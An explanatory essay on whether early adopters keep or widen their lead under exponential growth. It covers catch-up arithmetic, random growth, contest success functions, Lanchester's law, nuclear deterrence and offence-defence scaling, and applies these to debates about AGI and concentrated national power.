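# Power imbalances under exponential technological growth: early adopters, limits and late starters

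## What does the argument say, and which terms does it need?

Exponential growth is growth by a constant percentage per unit of time. If two countries or companies grow at the same percentage rate and one began earlier, it stays ahead by the same factor for as long as that growth lasts. For example, an economy that grows by 7 per cent a year doubles about every ten years, so a ten-year head start keeps it about twice as large as an otherwise identical economy. Writers on economic growth, arms races and artificial intelligence (AI) have based an argument about power on this arithmetic. They argue that if technology and wealth grow exponentially, a late starter may never catch up with the leader, the one who started first. If the leader has meanwhile taken a limited resource, the late starter may not even be able to try.

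The argument bundles together three claims. They rest on different assumptions, and it is possible to accept one of them and reject the others.

The most modest version of the argument is that imbalances persist, which requires only equal growth rates. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson uses the United States and the United Kingdom as an example. If one economy is eight times the size of the other and both grow at the same exponential rate, the larger stays eight times as large. Scott Alexander's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* summarises an essay on the blog No Set Gauge that applies the same reasoning to individuals. In that essay's scenario, AI does all the work, so nobody can rise by taking a job or founding a business. Everyone has access to about equally good AI investment advice and so earns about the same return,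 which keeps the distribution of wealth roughly the same.

A stronger claim is that imbalances can grow. This requires the leader to grow by a higher percentage than the actors behind it, whether for ordinary reasons such as better institutions or more investment, or because growth itself speeds up as an economy gets larger (superexponential growth). A modest difference in rates is enough if it lasts. An economy that grows at 3 per cent a year for seventy years ends up about 2.8 times as large as it would have at 1.5 per cent. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) applies these rates to the United States from 1950 to 2020 and concludes that the slower one would have left its economy roughly the size of Germany's. That looks exaggerated, since the actual American economy divided by 2.8 is still well above Germany's, but the effect is large either way.

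Another claim is that limits on resources can make an imbalance worse, because a leader may use a temporary advantage to take resources that are in fixed supply. MacAskill and Moorhouse mention rare earth minerals, good sites for power generation, and solar farms on the high seas or in space. A limit might instead help the late starter, if the leader reaches it first and has to stop growing while the late starter continues. The effect depends largely on whether each actor has its own limit or all of them draw on one stock.

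### Exponential growth and doubling time

Something of size N₀ that grows exponentially at rate g has size N(t) = N₀·e^(gt) after t years. Its doubling time T is ln 2 / g, or roughly 70 divided by the percentage rate, which gives 35 years at 2 per cent and 10 years at 7 per cent. The doubling time does not depend on size, so going from 1 to 2 takes as long as going from 1,000 to 2,000.

Growth tends to be exponential when the thing that grows also supplies the means of its own growth, as when machines make machines or profits pay for the next investment. In *An overview of models of technological singularity*, Anders Sandberg (2009) reviewed the mathematical models behind the idea of runaway technological change. He found that models with any growth generally have at least exponential growth, because the simplest feedback, an increase proportional to size, is already exponential. In one of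 his examples, every sector of an economy buys from the others. If the sectors reinvest everything they produce, output grows exponentially at a rate set by what they need from each other. If households consume some of the output, growth is usually still exponential.

If a late starter is L years behind on the same exponential curve, and the doubling time is T years, the leader is 2^(L/T) times as large. The same delay can therefore be trivial or crushing, depending on T. Sandberg reports the doubling times that the economist Robin Hanson fitted to the very long record of human output: 224,000 years for hunting, 909 years for farming and 6.3 years for industry. A ten-year delay leaves the leader less than 1 per cent larger at the farming rate, but three times as large at the industrial rate. Hanson's industrial figure is on the fast side, though. In *Flexible Law Wins* he puts the current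 doubling time at about fifteen years, which reduces the factor to 1.6. Davidson's essay for Forethought gives a doubling time of roughly thirty years for countries' output, which reduces it to 1.26.

Many people never see their own money grow exponentially. Sandberg's short essay *Additive, multiplicative, and exponential economics* explains why by separating three kinds of wealth growth. For a child or a very poor person, wealth grows additively, and saving means taking in more than they spend. With trade, loans and investment, growth becomes multiplicative, because someone with more money can buy and resell more for a larger profit, and can use that money as security to borrow more. With large invested savings and a long horizon, it becomes exponential, and the growth rate matters most. Sandberg loosely maps the three onto the precariat, the rising middle class and the modern upper class.

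Under additive growth, a head start shrinks in relative terms. If two people each save 100 a month and one started a year earlier, the earlier saver is always 1,200 ahead. When the later saver has been saving for two years, the earlier saver has 50 per cent more, but after twenty years only 5 per cent more. Under exponential growth, the ratio does not shrink in this way.

Sandberg goes further and writes that exponential growth "amplifies differences enormously", arguing that the wealthiest will have the highest growth rate. His claim that imbalances grow therefore assumes unequal growth rates. If rich and poor investors earned the same percentage, the ratio between their wealth would stay the same. He also points out that wealth can become concentrated without any growth. If people meet at random and exchange random amounts, some end up with far more than others.

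### Ratio gap, absolute gap and time lag

We can measure how far behind a late starter is in several ways, and switching between them causes a good deal of confusion. The ratio gap is the leader's size divided by the late starter's. The absolute gap is the leader's size minus the late starter's. The time lag is how long ago the leader was the size the late starter is now. In the table, both actors begin at size 1 and double every 10 years once they start growing, but the late starter doesn't start growing until year 10.

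| Year | Leader | Late starter | Ratio gap | Absolute gap | Time lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 10 years |
| 20 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 10 years |
| 30 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 10 years |
| 50 | 32 | 16 | 2 | 16 | 10 years |
| 100 | 1,024 | 512 | 2 | 512 | 10 years |

Whether the gap between the two actors is constant or widening depends on how it is measured. The lag and the ratio of the early adopter's size to the late starter's stay constant, while the absolute difference doubles every ten years, as both sizes do. That difference equals the late starter's size multiplied by the ratio minus one, so with a fixed ratio it grows whenever the late starter does.

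The absolute gap can become alarmingly large. In a popular article, *Is the Singularity Steering us Toward the Greatest Inequality in History?*, Leidich (2017) doubles the numbers 1 and 2 a hundred times each and gets a difference of 1.27 × 10^30, which he offers as a sign of what small initial inequalities can become. The subtraction is correct, but the larger number is still exactly twice the smaller one, as it was at the start, and a factor of two is not a small inequality.

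Daniel Kokotajlo made a subtler mistake of this kind in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), and later corrected it. He argued that a single project could get far enough ahead to take over the world even if the AI transition were gradual. "Soft takeoff" means something like the Industrial Revolution, but ten to a hundred times faster, and he thought a technological lead of between four months and three years might be enough. In his later *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he explained that he had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in years.

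In Kokotajlo's corrected model, each project keeps its discoveries to itself and finds new ideas at a rate proportional to the number it already has access to, which makes growth exponential. The leader's surplus of ideas then grows while its lead in years stays fixed. He compares this to two identical cars accelerating up a motorway ramp, where the distance between them grows but one stays three seconds behind the other. The error mattered to his conclusion because, if everyone innovates ten times faster, a project needs ten times as many unshared ideas to hold a lead of the same number of years.

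If a late starter follows the leader's path at a fixed delay, the time lag between them is constant whatever the shape of the path, but the ratio of the leader's level to the late starter's depends on that shape. The ratio shrinks towards 1 if growth is linear, stays constant if it is exponential, and rises if it is superexponential. A constant lag therefore does not guarantee that the late starter keeps its relative position.

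### Actors and power

An actor can be anything that accumulates resources and can use them with some unity of purpose, such as a state, a bloc of states, a firm or an organised group. Davidson's essay for Forethought deals mainly with single countries. It also covers trading blocs, such as the United States and its allies, which already produce more than half of world output, and an appendix considers one company. MacAskill and Moorhouse consider the possibility that power could be concentrated in even a single person.

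It matters whether the actors are states, blocs, companies or households. A bloc is bigger than any of its members but can break up. A company may find it easier than a country to act as a single unit, but it is subject to a government. Two countries can keep the same ratio to each other for decades while wealth within both moves to a small number of owners. A claim that some actors are falling behind can therefore be true of firms or households but false of states.

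Power means the ability to get one's way even when others resist, which is close to the sociologist Max Weber's definition. Output and technology add to that ability because they can provide weapons, allies and influence over the rules. The economist Philip Trammell warns in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that highly concentrated ownership of capital would bring a worrying concentration of political and military power. But nobody knows how much power a given amount of output or technology provides. The nanotechnology researcher Eric Drexler argues in *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* that present advantages in AI give little assurance of superiority later, because a conflict between AI systems might involve weapons and tactics that nobody knows yet. He also accepts that the gap could eventually become large enough for one side to dominate the other.

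The most extreme lead is what the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a decisive strategic advantage (the "DSA" in the title of Kokotajlo's review), which is large enough to achieve complete world domination. Kokotajlo notes that an actor with this advantage might be too cautious or too ethical to use it, or might try and fail through bad luck.

### Who has made the argument, and for what purpose

Versions of the argument predate the current interest in AI. In *Nanotechnology and International Security*, Mark Gubrud (1997) applied it to an arms race between countries with molecular machines that first build copies of themselves and then build weapons. A country's disadvantage in forces would roughly double with each generation of copying it missed. Gubrud thought such machines might copy themselves in as little as fifteen minutes, in which case a one-hour delay would mean four missed generations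 and a disadvantage of sixteen to one. The race would slow only when each side began to run out of matter and energy, possibly within hours. Each would then try to gain more from disputed zones such as space and the oceans.

That scenario includes both lasting ratios and a scramble over limits. But Gubrud thought it most reasonable to expect several powers, not a single winner, to get the technology at more or less the same time. He wanted to show that rivalry among them would be dangerously unstable and that they would ultimately need an integrated international security system.

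Hanson, who came to the subject through the history of growth, observes in *Flexible Law Wins* that the transitions to farming and industry were uneven, and that some places gained by being first with the new way of growing. His *History of Transition Inequality* gives an earlier example from biology, in which a probably tiny first lineage of multicellular organisms came to dominate the metabolism of life on Earth. In these cases, some jumped to a much faster growth rate while others were still growing slowly. They are evidence that imbalances can grow during such a jump, but weaker evidence about what happens once everyone has made it.

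Recent versions of the argument concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term that Gubrud's paper already used. AGI means AI that can do essentially all the cognitive work people do, though definitions differ. MacAskill and Moorhouse define it as AI that outperforms 90 per cent of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. In the Forethought essay, Davidson includes the automation of physical labour in the transition to AGI, so the growth he describes depends on robots as much as on software.

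Davidson asks whether the country that leads in AI could gain a decisive strategic advantage through economic growth alone, without attacking anyone or breaking an international norm. He leaves out the possibility that other countries would intervene by force, and says he holds his conclusions lightly. MacAskill and Moorhouse treat unequal growth as one of several routes to concentrated power, along with automated armies and military coups. They raise it to argue that the safe arrival of AGI involves more than making AI systems do what their developers intend. The precautions they propose include spreading data centres and the essential parts of the chip supply chain across democratic countries, and keeping the most advanced AI available to many parties within and across countries.

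## Can a late starter catch up when everyone grows exponentially?

A late starter never catches up if it grows at exactly the same rate as the leader. Growing faster by any fixed margin is enough for it to catch up eventually, however far behind it began, although this can take centuries.

### Equal growth rates

Suppose both actors begin at size N₀ and grow at rate g, but one begins D years after the other. In year t the leader has reached N₀·e^(gt) and the late starter N₀·e^(g(t − D)). Dividing the first by the second gives:

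ratio gap = e^(gD)

The year t cancels out, so the ratio is the same in year 20 as in year 2,000. It depends only on how much the leader grew before the late starter began.

If both actors double every thirty years, a ten-year delay leaves the leader 1.26 times as large as the late starter. If both double every year, the same delay leaves the leader 1,024 times as large. A one-month delay at the fast rate creates the same relative gap as a delay of two and a half years at the slow one.

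The slow case is close to recent experience. Output per person in the leading economies has grown by about 2 per cent a year since 1900, doubling every 35 years, according to Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth*. The fast case is a forecast about economies where machines do all the work. Davidson's essay for Forethought estimates that physical capital would double about once a year after AGI. *The industrial explosion* gives a similar figure for robot factories built with today's physical technology, once AI has taken over all cognitive work. In Forethought's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, Damon Binder also estimates roughly annual doubling, using input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others, and assuming that labour is free. No large economy has ever grown nearly this fast, and Davidson acknowledges that most economists don't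 expect AGI to speed up growth much.

The formula assumes that the late starter does not grow at all during the delay. Usually it is already growing slowly, at some rate h, and the ratio is then e^((g − h)D). If two equal economies double every thirty years, and one switches to annual doubling ten years before the other, the first ends up about 813 times as large. That is not much less than the 1,024 times it would reach if the second had not grown during those ten years.

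If one economy is R times the size of another and both grow at rate g, the larger one is ln R / g years ahead. An economy twice the size of its rival is thirty years ahead if both double every thirty years, but only one year ahead if both double every year. Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?* raises the possibility that having double a rival's output could mean thirty years of technological advantage. That is consistent with a doubling time of thirty years. It also requires the larger economy to be larger because its technology is better, since a country with twice the population and the same technology has no technological lead.

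### A late starter that grows faster

Now let the late starter grow at rate g₁ and the leader at rate g₂. If the leader is R times as large to begin with, the ratio after t years is R·e^((g₂ − g₁)t). Biologists use the same relation for competing populations. As Meszéna and Szathmáry (2001), in *Adaptive Dynamics of Parabolic Replicators*, put it in their study of self-copying molecules, the ratio of two populations changes at the difference between their growth rates. The late starter draws level when the ratio reaches 1, which happens after:

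t = ln R / (g₁ − g₂)

Davidson uses the example of the eightfold gap between the American and British economies. Britain would close it in about 208 years if it grew 1 percentage point faster than America, and in about 42 years if it grew 5 points faster. The table gives the times for other gaps.

| Starting ratio gap | 1 point faster | 3 points faster | 5 points faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 69 years | 23 years | 14 years |
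| 8 | 208 years | 69 years | 42 years |
| 100 | 461 years | 154 years | 92 years |
| 1,024 | 693 years | 231 years | 139 years |

(These times assume continuous compounding. With yearly compounding they are a few per cent longer.)

The time needed to catch up rises with the logarithm of the gap, so enormous leads protect the leader less than one might expect. A gap of 1,024 is 128 times as large as a gap of 8, but takes only about three and a third times as long to close. If the late starter's annual growth rate is 1 percentage point higher, each tenfold increase in the leader's initial lead adds 230 years.

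For most of that time the late starter may seem to be losing, if one looks only at the absolute gap. Suppose the leader has size 8 and grows at 2 per cent, while the late starter has size 1 and grows at 3 per cent. The ratio gap shrinks from the first year. But the absolute gap, which starts at 7, widens for about 167 years and reaches 76, because the leader's larger economy adds more each year despite its slower growth rate. The gap then closes in the remaining 41 years.

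Faster growth widens the gap that a delay creates, but it doesn't necessarily make the gap take longer to close. That depends on whether the late starter's growth advantage is a fixed number of percentage points or a fixed proportion of the leader's rate. If the leader grows at rate g and the late starter begins D years later but grows a tenth faster, the logarithm of the initial ratio between them is gD and the difference in rates is g/10. Catching up therefore takes 10D years, whatever g is. A ten-year delay takes a hundred years to make up, whether the leader doubles every thirty years or every year. The initial ratio is far larger in the fast case, but the late starter also closes it much faster.

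### Shares of the total

Power often depends on an actor's share of the world's resources, so it helps to rewrite the result in terms of shares. Let s be one actor's share of the total when there are two actors, so that the other's share is 1 − s. The ratio s/(1 − s) grows exponentially at the rate g₁ − g₂, and it follows that:

ds/dt = s(1 − s)(g₁ − g₂)

This produces an S-curve. The share changes slowly when s is close to 0 or 1, and fastest when the two actors are equal. An actor with a 3-point advantage needs about 80 years to go from 1 per cent of the total to 10 per cent, and another 73 years to reach half. It then needs 73 years to reach 90 per cent and 80 more to reach 99 per cent. It gains about a quarter of a percentage point a year when its share is 10 per cent, and about three quarters of a point when its share is half.

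With more than two actors, each actor's share grows at that actor's own growth rate minus the size-weighted average rate. This average rises as the faster growers become a larger part of the total. An actor can therefore gain share for a long time and then start to lose it, even if its own growth never slows. Suppose three actors hold 90, 9 and 1 per cent of the total and grow at 2, 3 and 5 per cent a year. At first the average is 2.1 per cent, so the middle actor gains share. After 150 years the shares are about 41, 18 and 41 per cent, and the average has risen to 3.4 per cent, so the middle actor is losing share.

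In the long run only the fastest grower keeps a significant share. Szathmáry, in *A Radically New Way to Tune Compound Interest*, describes the slower of two exponentially growing populations as "diluted out", even though both grow without limit. The share equation is the same if the total is fixed and each can grow only at the other's expense, but the slower one then shrinks. If a leader grows at 2 per cent a year and its rival at 5 per cent, the leader's share falls from 90 per cent to half in 73 years, by which time it is more than four times as rich as when it started. It would have lost almost half of what it had if the total were fixed.

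Exponential growth alone doesn't protect a leader from a late starter that grows faster. von Kiedrowski and Szathmáry (2012) make this point in *The monetary growth order*, which compares compound interest with the chemistry of self-copying molecules. The more efficient competitor displaces the other whatever their initial concentrations, and a larger start for the weaker one only prolongs the process. They also give a final ratio of 1 for equally efficient competitors, but this is true only if the two start equal, because otherwise the starting ratio persists.

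This result holds only if the difference in growth rates lasts, and among countries such differences rarely do. *Asiaphoria Meets Regression to the Mean* (Pritchett and Summers, 2014) compares the growth of output per person across decades from 1950 to 2010, for up to 142 countries. The correlation between a country's growth in one decade and in the next was between 0.24 and 0.36. With two decades in between, it was 0.15 in one comparison and slightly below zero in the other. In the paper's regressions, a country that grew 1 percentage point faster than average in one decade typically grew 0.2 to 0.4 points faster than average in the next.

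That is a serious obstacle for a late starter. If it grows 5 percentage points faster than the leader for a decade, then keeps 30 per cent of its growth advantage from each decade to the next, it will gain on the leader by a factor of only about two over all future time. It would never close an eightfold gap, which a constant 5-point advantage would close in 42 years. Some countries do much better than this average pattern, and China had done so for 35 years when Pritchett and Summers wrote. But the same pattern applies to leaders, who can't count on keeping an unusually high growth rate either.

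### What "permanently behind" assumes

The conclusion that a late starter stays behind by the same factor for ever requires all of the following:

- The growth rates are equal and stay equal. Even a tenth of a point in the late starter's favour would close an eightfold gap, though it would take about 2,080 years.
- Growth rates don't depend on size. At 5 per cent interest, as von Kiedrowski and Szathmáry calculate, one euro and a billion euros both multiply by 148 in a century. If larger actors grew faster the gap would widen, and if smaller ones did it would narrow.
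- Nobody copies. A late starter that can adopt the leader's discoveries may grow faster for as long as it is behind.
- Neither side runs into a limit on land, energy or anything else that growth needs.
- There are no shocks. Exponential growth has no tendency to restore an earlier ratio after a disturbance. If a war destroys half of the leader's economy and both sides then grow as before, an eightfold gap becomes a fourfold gap and remains one.

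An exactly constant lead is therefore a borderline case between one that shrinks and one that grows. In the RAND report *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Tobias Sytsma (2026) modelled two blocs competing after the arrival of AGI. He ran thousands of simulations with widely varying assumptions about the spread of technology, investment and hardware, and found two main patterns. In one, the spread of technology and slow investment wore down the early lead. In the other, the leader's gains funded further gains, and even a modest lead grew to an extreme size. Sytsma presents these results as possibilities under idealised conditions, not as a forecast, so they don't show which pattern is more likely.

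### Random growth

Shocks smaller than a war can also create gaps. If growth varies from year to year and the variations don't cancel out, actors who start equal will become unequal even when none of them is better at growing.

The standard description of this is Gibrat's law, after Robert Gibrat, who proposed it in 1931. In the definition that Gabaix (2008), in *Power Laws in Economics and Finance*, gives, the distribution of an actor's percentage growth rate is independent of its size. A large firm and a small firm are equally likely to grow by 10 per cent next year, and equally likely to shrink by 10 per cent. Each year's size is the previous year's size S multiplied by a random factor γ. The logarithm of size is then a sum of independent random steps, and its variance grows in proportion to time:

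var(ln S_t) = var(ln S₀) + t·var(ln γ)

For equal starters, the first term on the right is zero. If the yearly steps have a standard deviation of σ, the standard deviation of log size after t years is σ√t.

Suppose that two firms start equal, have the same prospects and have independent luck, with σ equal to 10 per cent. After 25 years there is an even chance that one of them is at least 1.6 times as large as the other. This ratio rises to 2.6 after 100 years and 6.7 after 400 years. Luck alone produces these gaps, but someone comparing the firms after 400 years would be tempted to credit better management or an earlier start.

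Luck can hide a real advantage for a long time. The effect of a lasting advantage grows in proportion to time, while the spread due to luck grows only with the square root of time, so the advantage eventually outweighs luck. But with the same 10 per cent variation, it takes 200 years for the expected lead of a firm with a 1-point advantage to equal one standard deviation of luck.

Random growth also means that no lead is strictly permanent. If two actors have the same average growth in log terms, the logarithm of the ratio between them follows a random walk with no trend, which eventually crosses zero. With 10 per cent variation, an actor that starts eight times smaller has roughly a one-in-seven chance of drawing level within a hundred years and a 45 per cent chance within four hundred. So luck widens the typical gap between actors but also allows any leader to be overtaken.

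Chance can concentrate wealth in the hands of a few, even among many equally skilled people. Fargione, Lehman and Polasky (2011), in *Entrepreneurs, Chance, and the Deterministic Concentration of Wealth*, simulated 100,000 entrepreneurs with equal starting capital and equal skill. Each reinvested everything and earned a random return each year, averaging 5 per cent. Given enough time, an arbitrarily small fraction of them came to own nearly everything. The speed depended on how much returns varied, not on their average, so wealth became concentrated in shrinking economies as well as growing ones. In one set of simulations, the richest 1 per cent's share of all wealth rose from 40 to 90 per cent in a century. The article gives the variance of returns in that case as 0.3, but its timings fit a standard deviation of 0.3. That means swings of about 30 per cent a year, which are large even for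 the owner of a single business.

In Fargione and colleagues' model, dividing estates between two heirs every 80 years on average barely slowed the concentration of wealth. Wealth concentrated faster when success in one year made success in the next more likely. A tax on the largest inherited fortunes stopped the concentration, although the tax affected only the top 0.1 per cent.

Real size distributions don't spread out forever, so something must counteract the spread that Gibrat's law implies. Josef Steindl's *Size Distributions in Economics* reviews possible explanations. Michał Kalecki assumed that the chances of growth decline as size increases, which keeps the variance constant. Herbert Simon assumed that a steady stream of small new entrants offsets the growth of older ones. New entrants are late starters, so in Simon's model the overall distribution can be stable while individual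 late starters remain far behind.

The law is also only an approximation of how firms grow. *Size and The Growth of Firms* (1965) reports that studies of the period up to the early 1950s had supported it, but that large firms grew at a significantly faster percentage rate than small ones in the following decade. When large firms grow faster, a smaller firm is much less likely to catch up by luck, even if the larger firm got ahead that way.

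## Does a constant ratio of resources mean a constant balance of power?

If a leader always has exactly twice the resources of a late starter, its ability to defeat the late starter may still rise, fall or stay the same over time. The result depends on how resources turn into success, which differs between kinds of conflict.

Economists describe the link between resources and power with contest success functions, formulas that turn the resources each side commits into its chance of winning. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, notes that the result can also stand for each side's share of a prize, and that the contest may be a battle, an election, a strike or a lawsuit. The formulas matter even when nobody fights. The survey *Economics of Conflict* points out that arms also serve as a deterrent and a bargaining tool, so a state that would probably lose a war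 may have to give way without fighting one.

### Ratios and differences

Let A be the leader's resources and B the late starter's. The usual formula, which comes from the economist Gordon Tullock, uses the ratio between them:

leader's chance = A^m / (A^m + B^m)

The exponent m sets how strongly an advantage in resources affects the chance of winning. A leader with twice the resources has a 59 per cent chance of winning if m is 0.5, 67 per cent if m is 1 and 89 per cent if m is 3. Multiplying both sides' resources by the same number doesn't change these chances, because the number cancels out.

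Hirshleifer proposed an alternative that uses the difference:

leader's chance = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(A − B)))

Here k sets how much each extra unit counts. Only the absolute gap matters, and that gap widens when both sides grow at the same rate. In the table, one side starts with 2 units and the other with 1, m and k are both 1, and both sides double three times.

| Leader | Late starter | Leader's chance, ratio form | Leader's chance, difference form |
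|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 67% | 73% |
| 4 | 2 | 67% | 88% |
| 8 | 4 | 67% | 98% |
| 16 | 8 | 67% | 99.97% |

The late starter keeps its one-in-three chance under the ratio form, however long the growth lasts. Under the difference form, its chance falls to about one in 3,000, even though it has become eight times as rich.

The choice of form also matters when a late starter is catching up. In the earlier example, a leader of size 8 grows at 2 per cent and a late starter of size 1 grows at 3 per cent. In the ratio form with m at 1, the late starter's chance of winning rises from 11 per cent to 40 per cent over the first 167 years. In the difference form with k at 0.1, it falls from 33 per cent to 0.05 per cent over those years because the absolute gap is still widening, then recovers to 50 per cent in the remaining 41 years before the two are equal in size. A leader considering preventive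 war would therefore do best to attack immediately under the ratio form, but after 167 years under the difference form.

Hirshleifer thought the ratio form suits near-ideal conditions: a uniform battlefield, full information, and weapons that stay effective. He expected the difference form to apply where there are refuges, where information is imperfect, and where the winner gets tired or distracted. Under those conditions the loser can keep something. But under the ratio form, a side that commits nothing gets nothing, even if its opponent commits very little.

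In his example, a prize is worth 400 to one side and 100 to the other, with k at 0.04. The side that values it more commits about 66 units of effort. The other does best to commit nothing, and still keeps about 7 per cent of the prize. His model also allows mutual disarmament to be stable, which it never is in the ratio form because the first side to arm even slightly would take everything. With k at 0.04, disarmament is stable as long as the prize is worth no more than 100 units of effort to either side. If growth raises the prize's value above that level and k stays the same, disarmament stops being stable.

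The collapse in the table depends on holding k constant, though, and it is doubtful that k would stay constant over several doublings of the economy. With k fixed at 1, a side with 102 units has the same 73 per cent chance against 101 as a side with 2 has against 1, which is hard to believe of armies. If k halves whenever both sides double, the leader's chance in the difference form also stays at 73 per cent. Hirshleifer was comparing contests at a given scale and did not study growth. He preferred the difference form because he wanted to explain how a weak side can keep something, and the collapse fits badly with that aim.

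### Lanchester's square law

Frederick Lanchester, a British engineer, published a simple model of battle in 1916. Each side loses units at a rate proportional to the number of enemies firing at it:

dA/dt = −bB and dB/dt = −aA

The constants a and b measure how quickly one unit of each force destroys the enemy. It follows that aA² − bB² stays the same throughout the battle, which is why this is called the square law. Suppose 2 units fight 1 of equal quality. The difference of the squares is 4 − 1 = 3, so when the smaller force is gone the larger one has √3, or about 1.73, units left, which is 87 per cent of its original strength.

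The result is the same for 2,000 against 1,000, so equal growth doesn't change it. The balance stays constant, but the smaller side always loses. Hirshleifer points out that Lanchester's model is the limit of the ratio form as m goes to infinity, where any advantage guarantees victory. A force only 2 per cent larger than its enemy would win with about 20 per cent of its strength left.

The law assumes that every unit can fire at any enemy unit, that fire shifts immediately to the survivors, and that both sides commit everything at once and fight to the end. If a force twice the enemy's size instead arrives in two equal halves, one after the other, the first half and the enemy destroy each other and only the second half survives. Half of the larger force is also lost if the ground is so narrow that units can only fight one against one. In real battles, the shift from likely defeat to likely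 victory also seems more gradual than the law implies. Hirshleifer cites curves that the military historian Trevor Dupuy drew for Allied and German forces in the Second World War, in which returns to extra force begin to diminish near equal strength. Dupuy attributed the small gap between that point and exact equality to the German army's better performance per unit.

In Lanchester's square law, a force's strength rises with the square of its numbers but only in proportion to its quality, so each unit in a force outnumbered two to one must destroy enemies four times as fast to hold them off. A large technological lead might still achieve this. Clancy and Naugle (2026), in *AI Sovereignty*, argue that a country with mostly fifth-generation fighter aircraft would fare well against a larger fleet of second-generation ones. They propose measuring national AI power similarly, by counting advanced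 models in the latest generations as well as total computing power. They offer the fighter comparison as an analogy and haven't tested it. If it holds, a fixed time lag becomes more dangerous as progress speeds up, because the same delay then spans more generations.

### Gross and net resources

Any such formula needs a measure of resources, and the usual ones may be wrong. In *The Power of Nations*, Beckley (2018) argues that gross domestic product (GDP) and population are misleading because they count a country's assets but not its liabilities. A populous country can produce a great deal but use up most of it on production itself, its people's welfare and keeping order. It can use only the remainder, its net resources, against other countries.

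Beckley approximates this remainder by multiplying GDP by GDP per person, according to ISSF's *Roundtable 11-11 on Unrivaled*, a discussion of his book. If two countries have the same output but one has four times the population, the more populous country scores a quarter as much. This is a crude substitute for a balance sheet because it doesn't subtract actual costs.

The evidence for giving income per person so much weight comes partly from Beckley (2010), an earlier study of why some states fight better than others. According to a summary in the Wilson Quarterly (2010), a country's income per person was the best single predictor of which side won across 381 battles since 1900. In empirical studies, according to the same summary, the size of defence budgets, armies and weapons stocks predicted the winner no better than a coin toss.

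That result concerns battles, and a state can win most of its battles and still lose the war. The test also used only income per person, which is half of the later index. In Afghanistan the United States was far ahead on any such measure and still failed to keep the Taliban from power. *Deficiency of Disparity* examines that war, the Russo-Japanese War and the war in Ukraine, and concludes that readiness, the ability to send forces abroad and foreign intervention affect outcomes more than abstract measures of power do.

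Equal growth can also change the ratio between two countries' resources when those resources are counted net. *The Balance of Power and War* describes a measure called surplus domestic product, which is GDP minus the minimum cost of keeping the population alive. Suppose a leader produces 200 and needs 50 for subsistence, while a late starter produces 100 and needs 80. The leader has twice the output but 7.5 times the surplus (150 against 20). If both outputs double and subsistence costs stay the same, the surpluses become 350 and 120, and the ratio falls to about 2.9. After two more doublings, it is about 2.2.

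Equal growth therefore strengthens the late starter in this example, even though the ratio of gross output never changes. The effect is weaker if costs rise with income, as welfare and security costs tend to. On Beckley's own index, equal growth with constant populations doesn't change the ratio.

### Absolute thresholds

Nuclear weapons are the clearest case in which parity doesn't matter. A country that can still destroy a rival's main cities after a surprise attack can deter that rival with far fewer weapons than the rival has. Strategists call this minimum deterrence. Suppose a country has 100 warheads, of which 50 would survive an attack and 25 would then reach their targets. If the prospect of losing 20 cities would deter the rival, the country has enough warheads whether the rival has 500 or 5,000.

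The deterrent is most vulnerable to a fall in the share of warheads that survive. If the leader learns to track submarines and only a tenth survive, five get through and the deterrent fails. A growing leader therefore threatens a small nuclear power mainly by improving its sensors and defences, or by building enough extra weapons to destroy more launchers. A secure deterrent is a serious obstacle to a decisive strategic advantage.

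Growth at a constant ratio can even help the small nuclear power. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, discuss a model of missile attacks on a warship. If the attacker fires A missiles and the defender fires D interceptors, the expected number of hits is:

hits = Q·A·(1 − P)^(D/A)

Suppose each interceptor has a 50% chance of destroying its missile (P = 0.5), every surviving missile hits (Q = 1), and there are two interceptors for each missile. A quarter of the missiles then get through on average, so 20 missiles produce 5 hits and 200 produce 50. The number of hits rises tenfold even though the ratio of missiles to interceptors stays the same. If the same arithmetic applied to nuclear missiles, a country that needed 20 hits to deter its rival would have gained a deterrent.

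### Attack and defence as both sides invest more

Garfinkel and Dafoe use the missile model as part of a broader argument. Scholars often define the balance between offence and defence as the ratio of attacker to defender spending needed for the attacker to win. If it takes $3 million to overcome $1 million of defences, that definition implies $6 million will overcome $2 million. Garfinkel and Dafoe see no reason to assume this. They find that in many conflicts, as both sides invest more, growth first favours the attacker and later the defender.

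Their model of a ground invasion shows why. An attacker can strike at any of several points along a front. The defender doesn't know which, so it spreads its forces evenly, while the attacker masses its forces at a few points. The result also depends on the assumptions that the attacker needs a local advantage to break through, because defenders fight from cover, and that only a limited number of troops can be useful in one place.

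At low force levels, the defender is spread thin everywhere, and extra troops let the attacker exploit more gaps. At high levels, the defender can hold the whole line densely, and the attacker has no room for the extra troops it would need to gain local superiority.

They apply similar reasoning to zero days, software flaws that an attacker has found and the defender hasn't. When both sides find few flaws, they mostly find different ones, so more searching by both sides gives the attacker more flaws to use. Once the defender finds nearly all the flaws, the attacker has few left to use.

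The table applies their formulas to an attacker that always has twice the defender's resources. The front has ten points, each point fits at most one unit of force, and a breakthrough needs a local advantage of two to one. The software has ten flaws, and one unit of effort finds one flaw on average.

| Attacker | Defender | Force that breaks through | Zero days the attacker gains |
|---|---|---|---|
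| 2 | 1 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| 4 | 2 | 2.4 | 3.2 |
| 8 | 4 | 1.6 | 4.8 |
| 16 | 8 | 0 | 2.0 |
| 32 | 16 | 0 | 0 |

In the invasion model, a defender with 5 units is safe from an attacker of any size, because half a unit at each point can stop the largest force an attacker can bring there. Much like a secure deterrent, this defense requires a fixed minimum of resources, which a late starter that keeps growing will eventually reach even if the leader is always far ahead.

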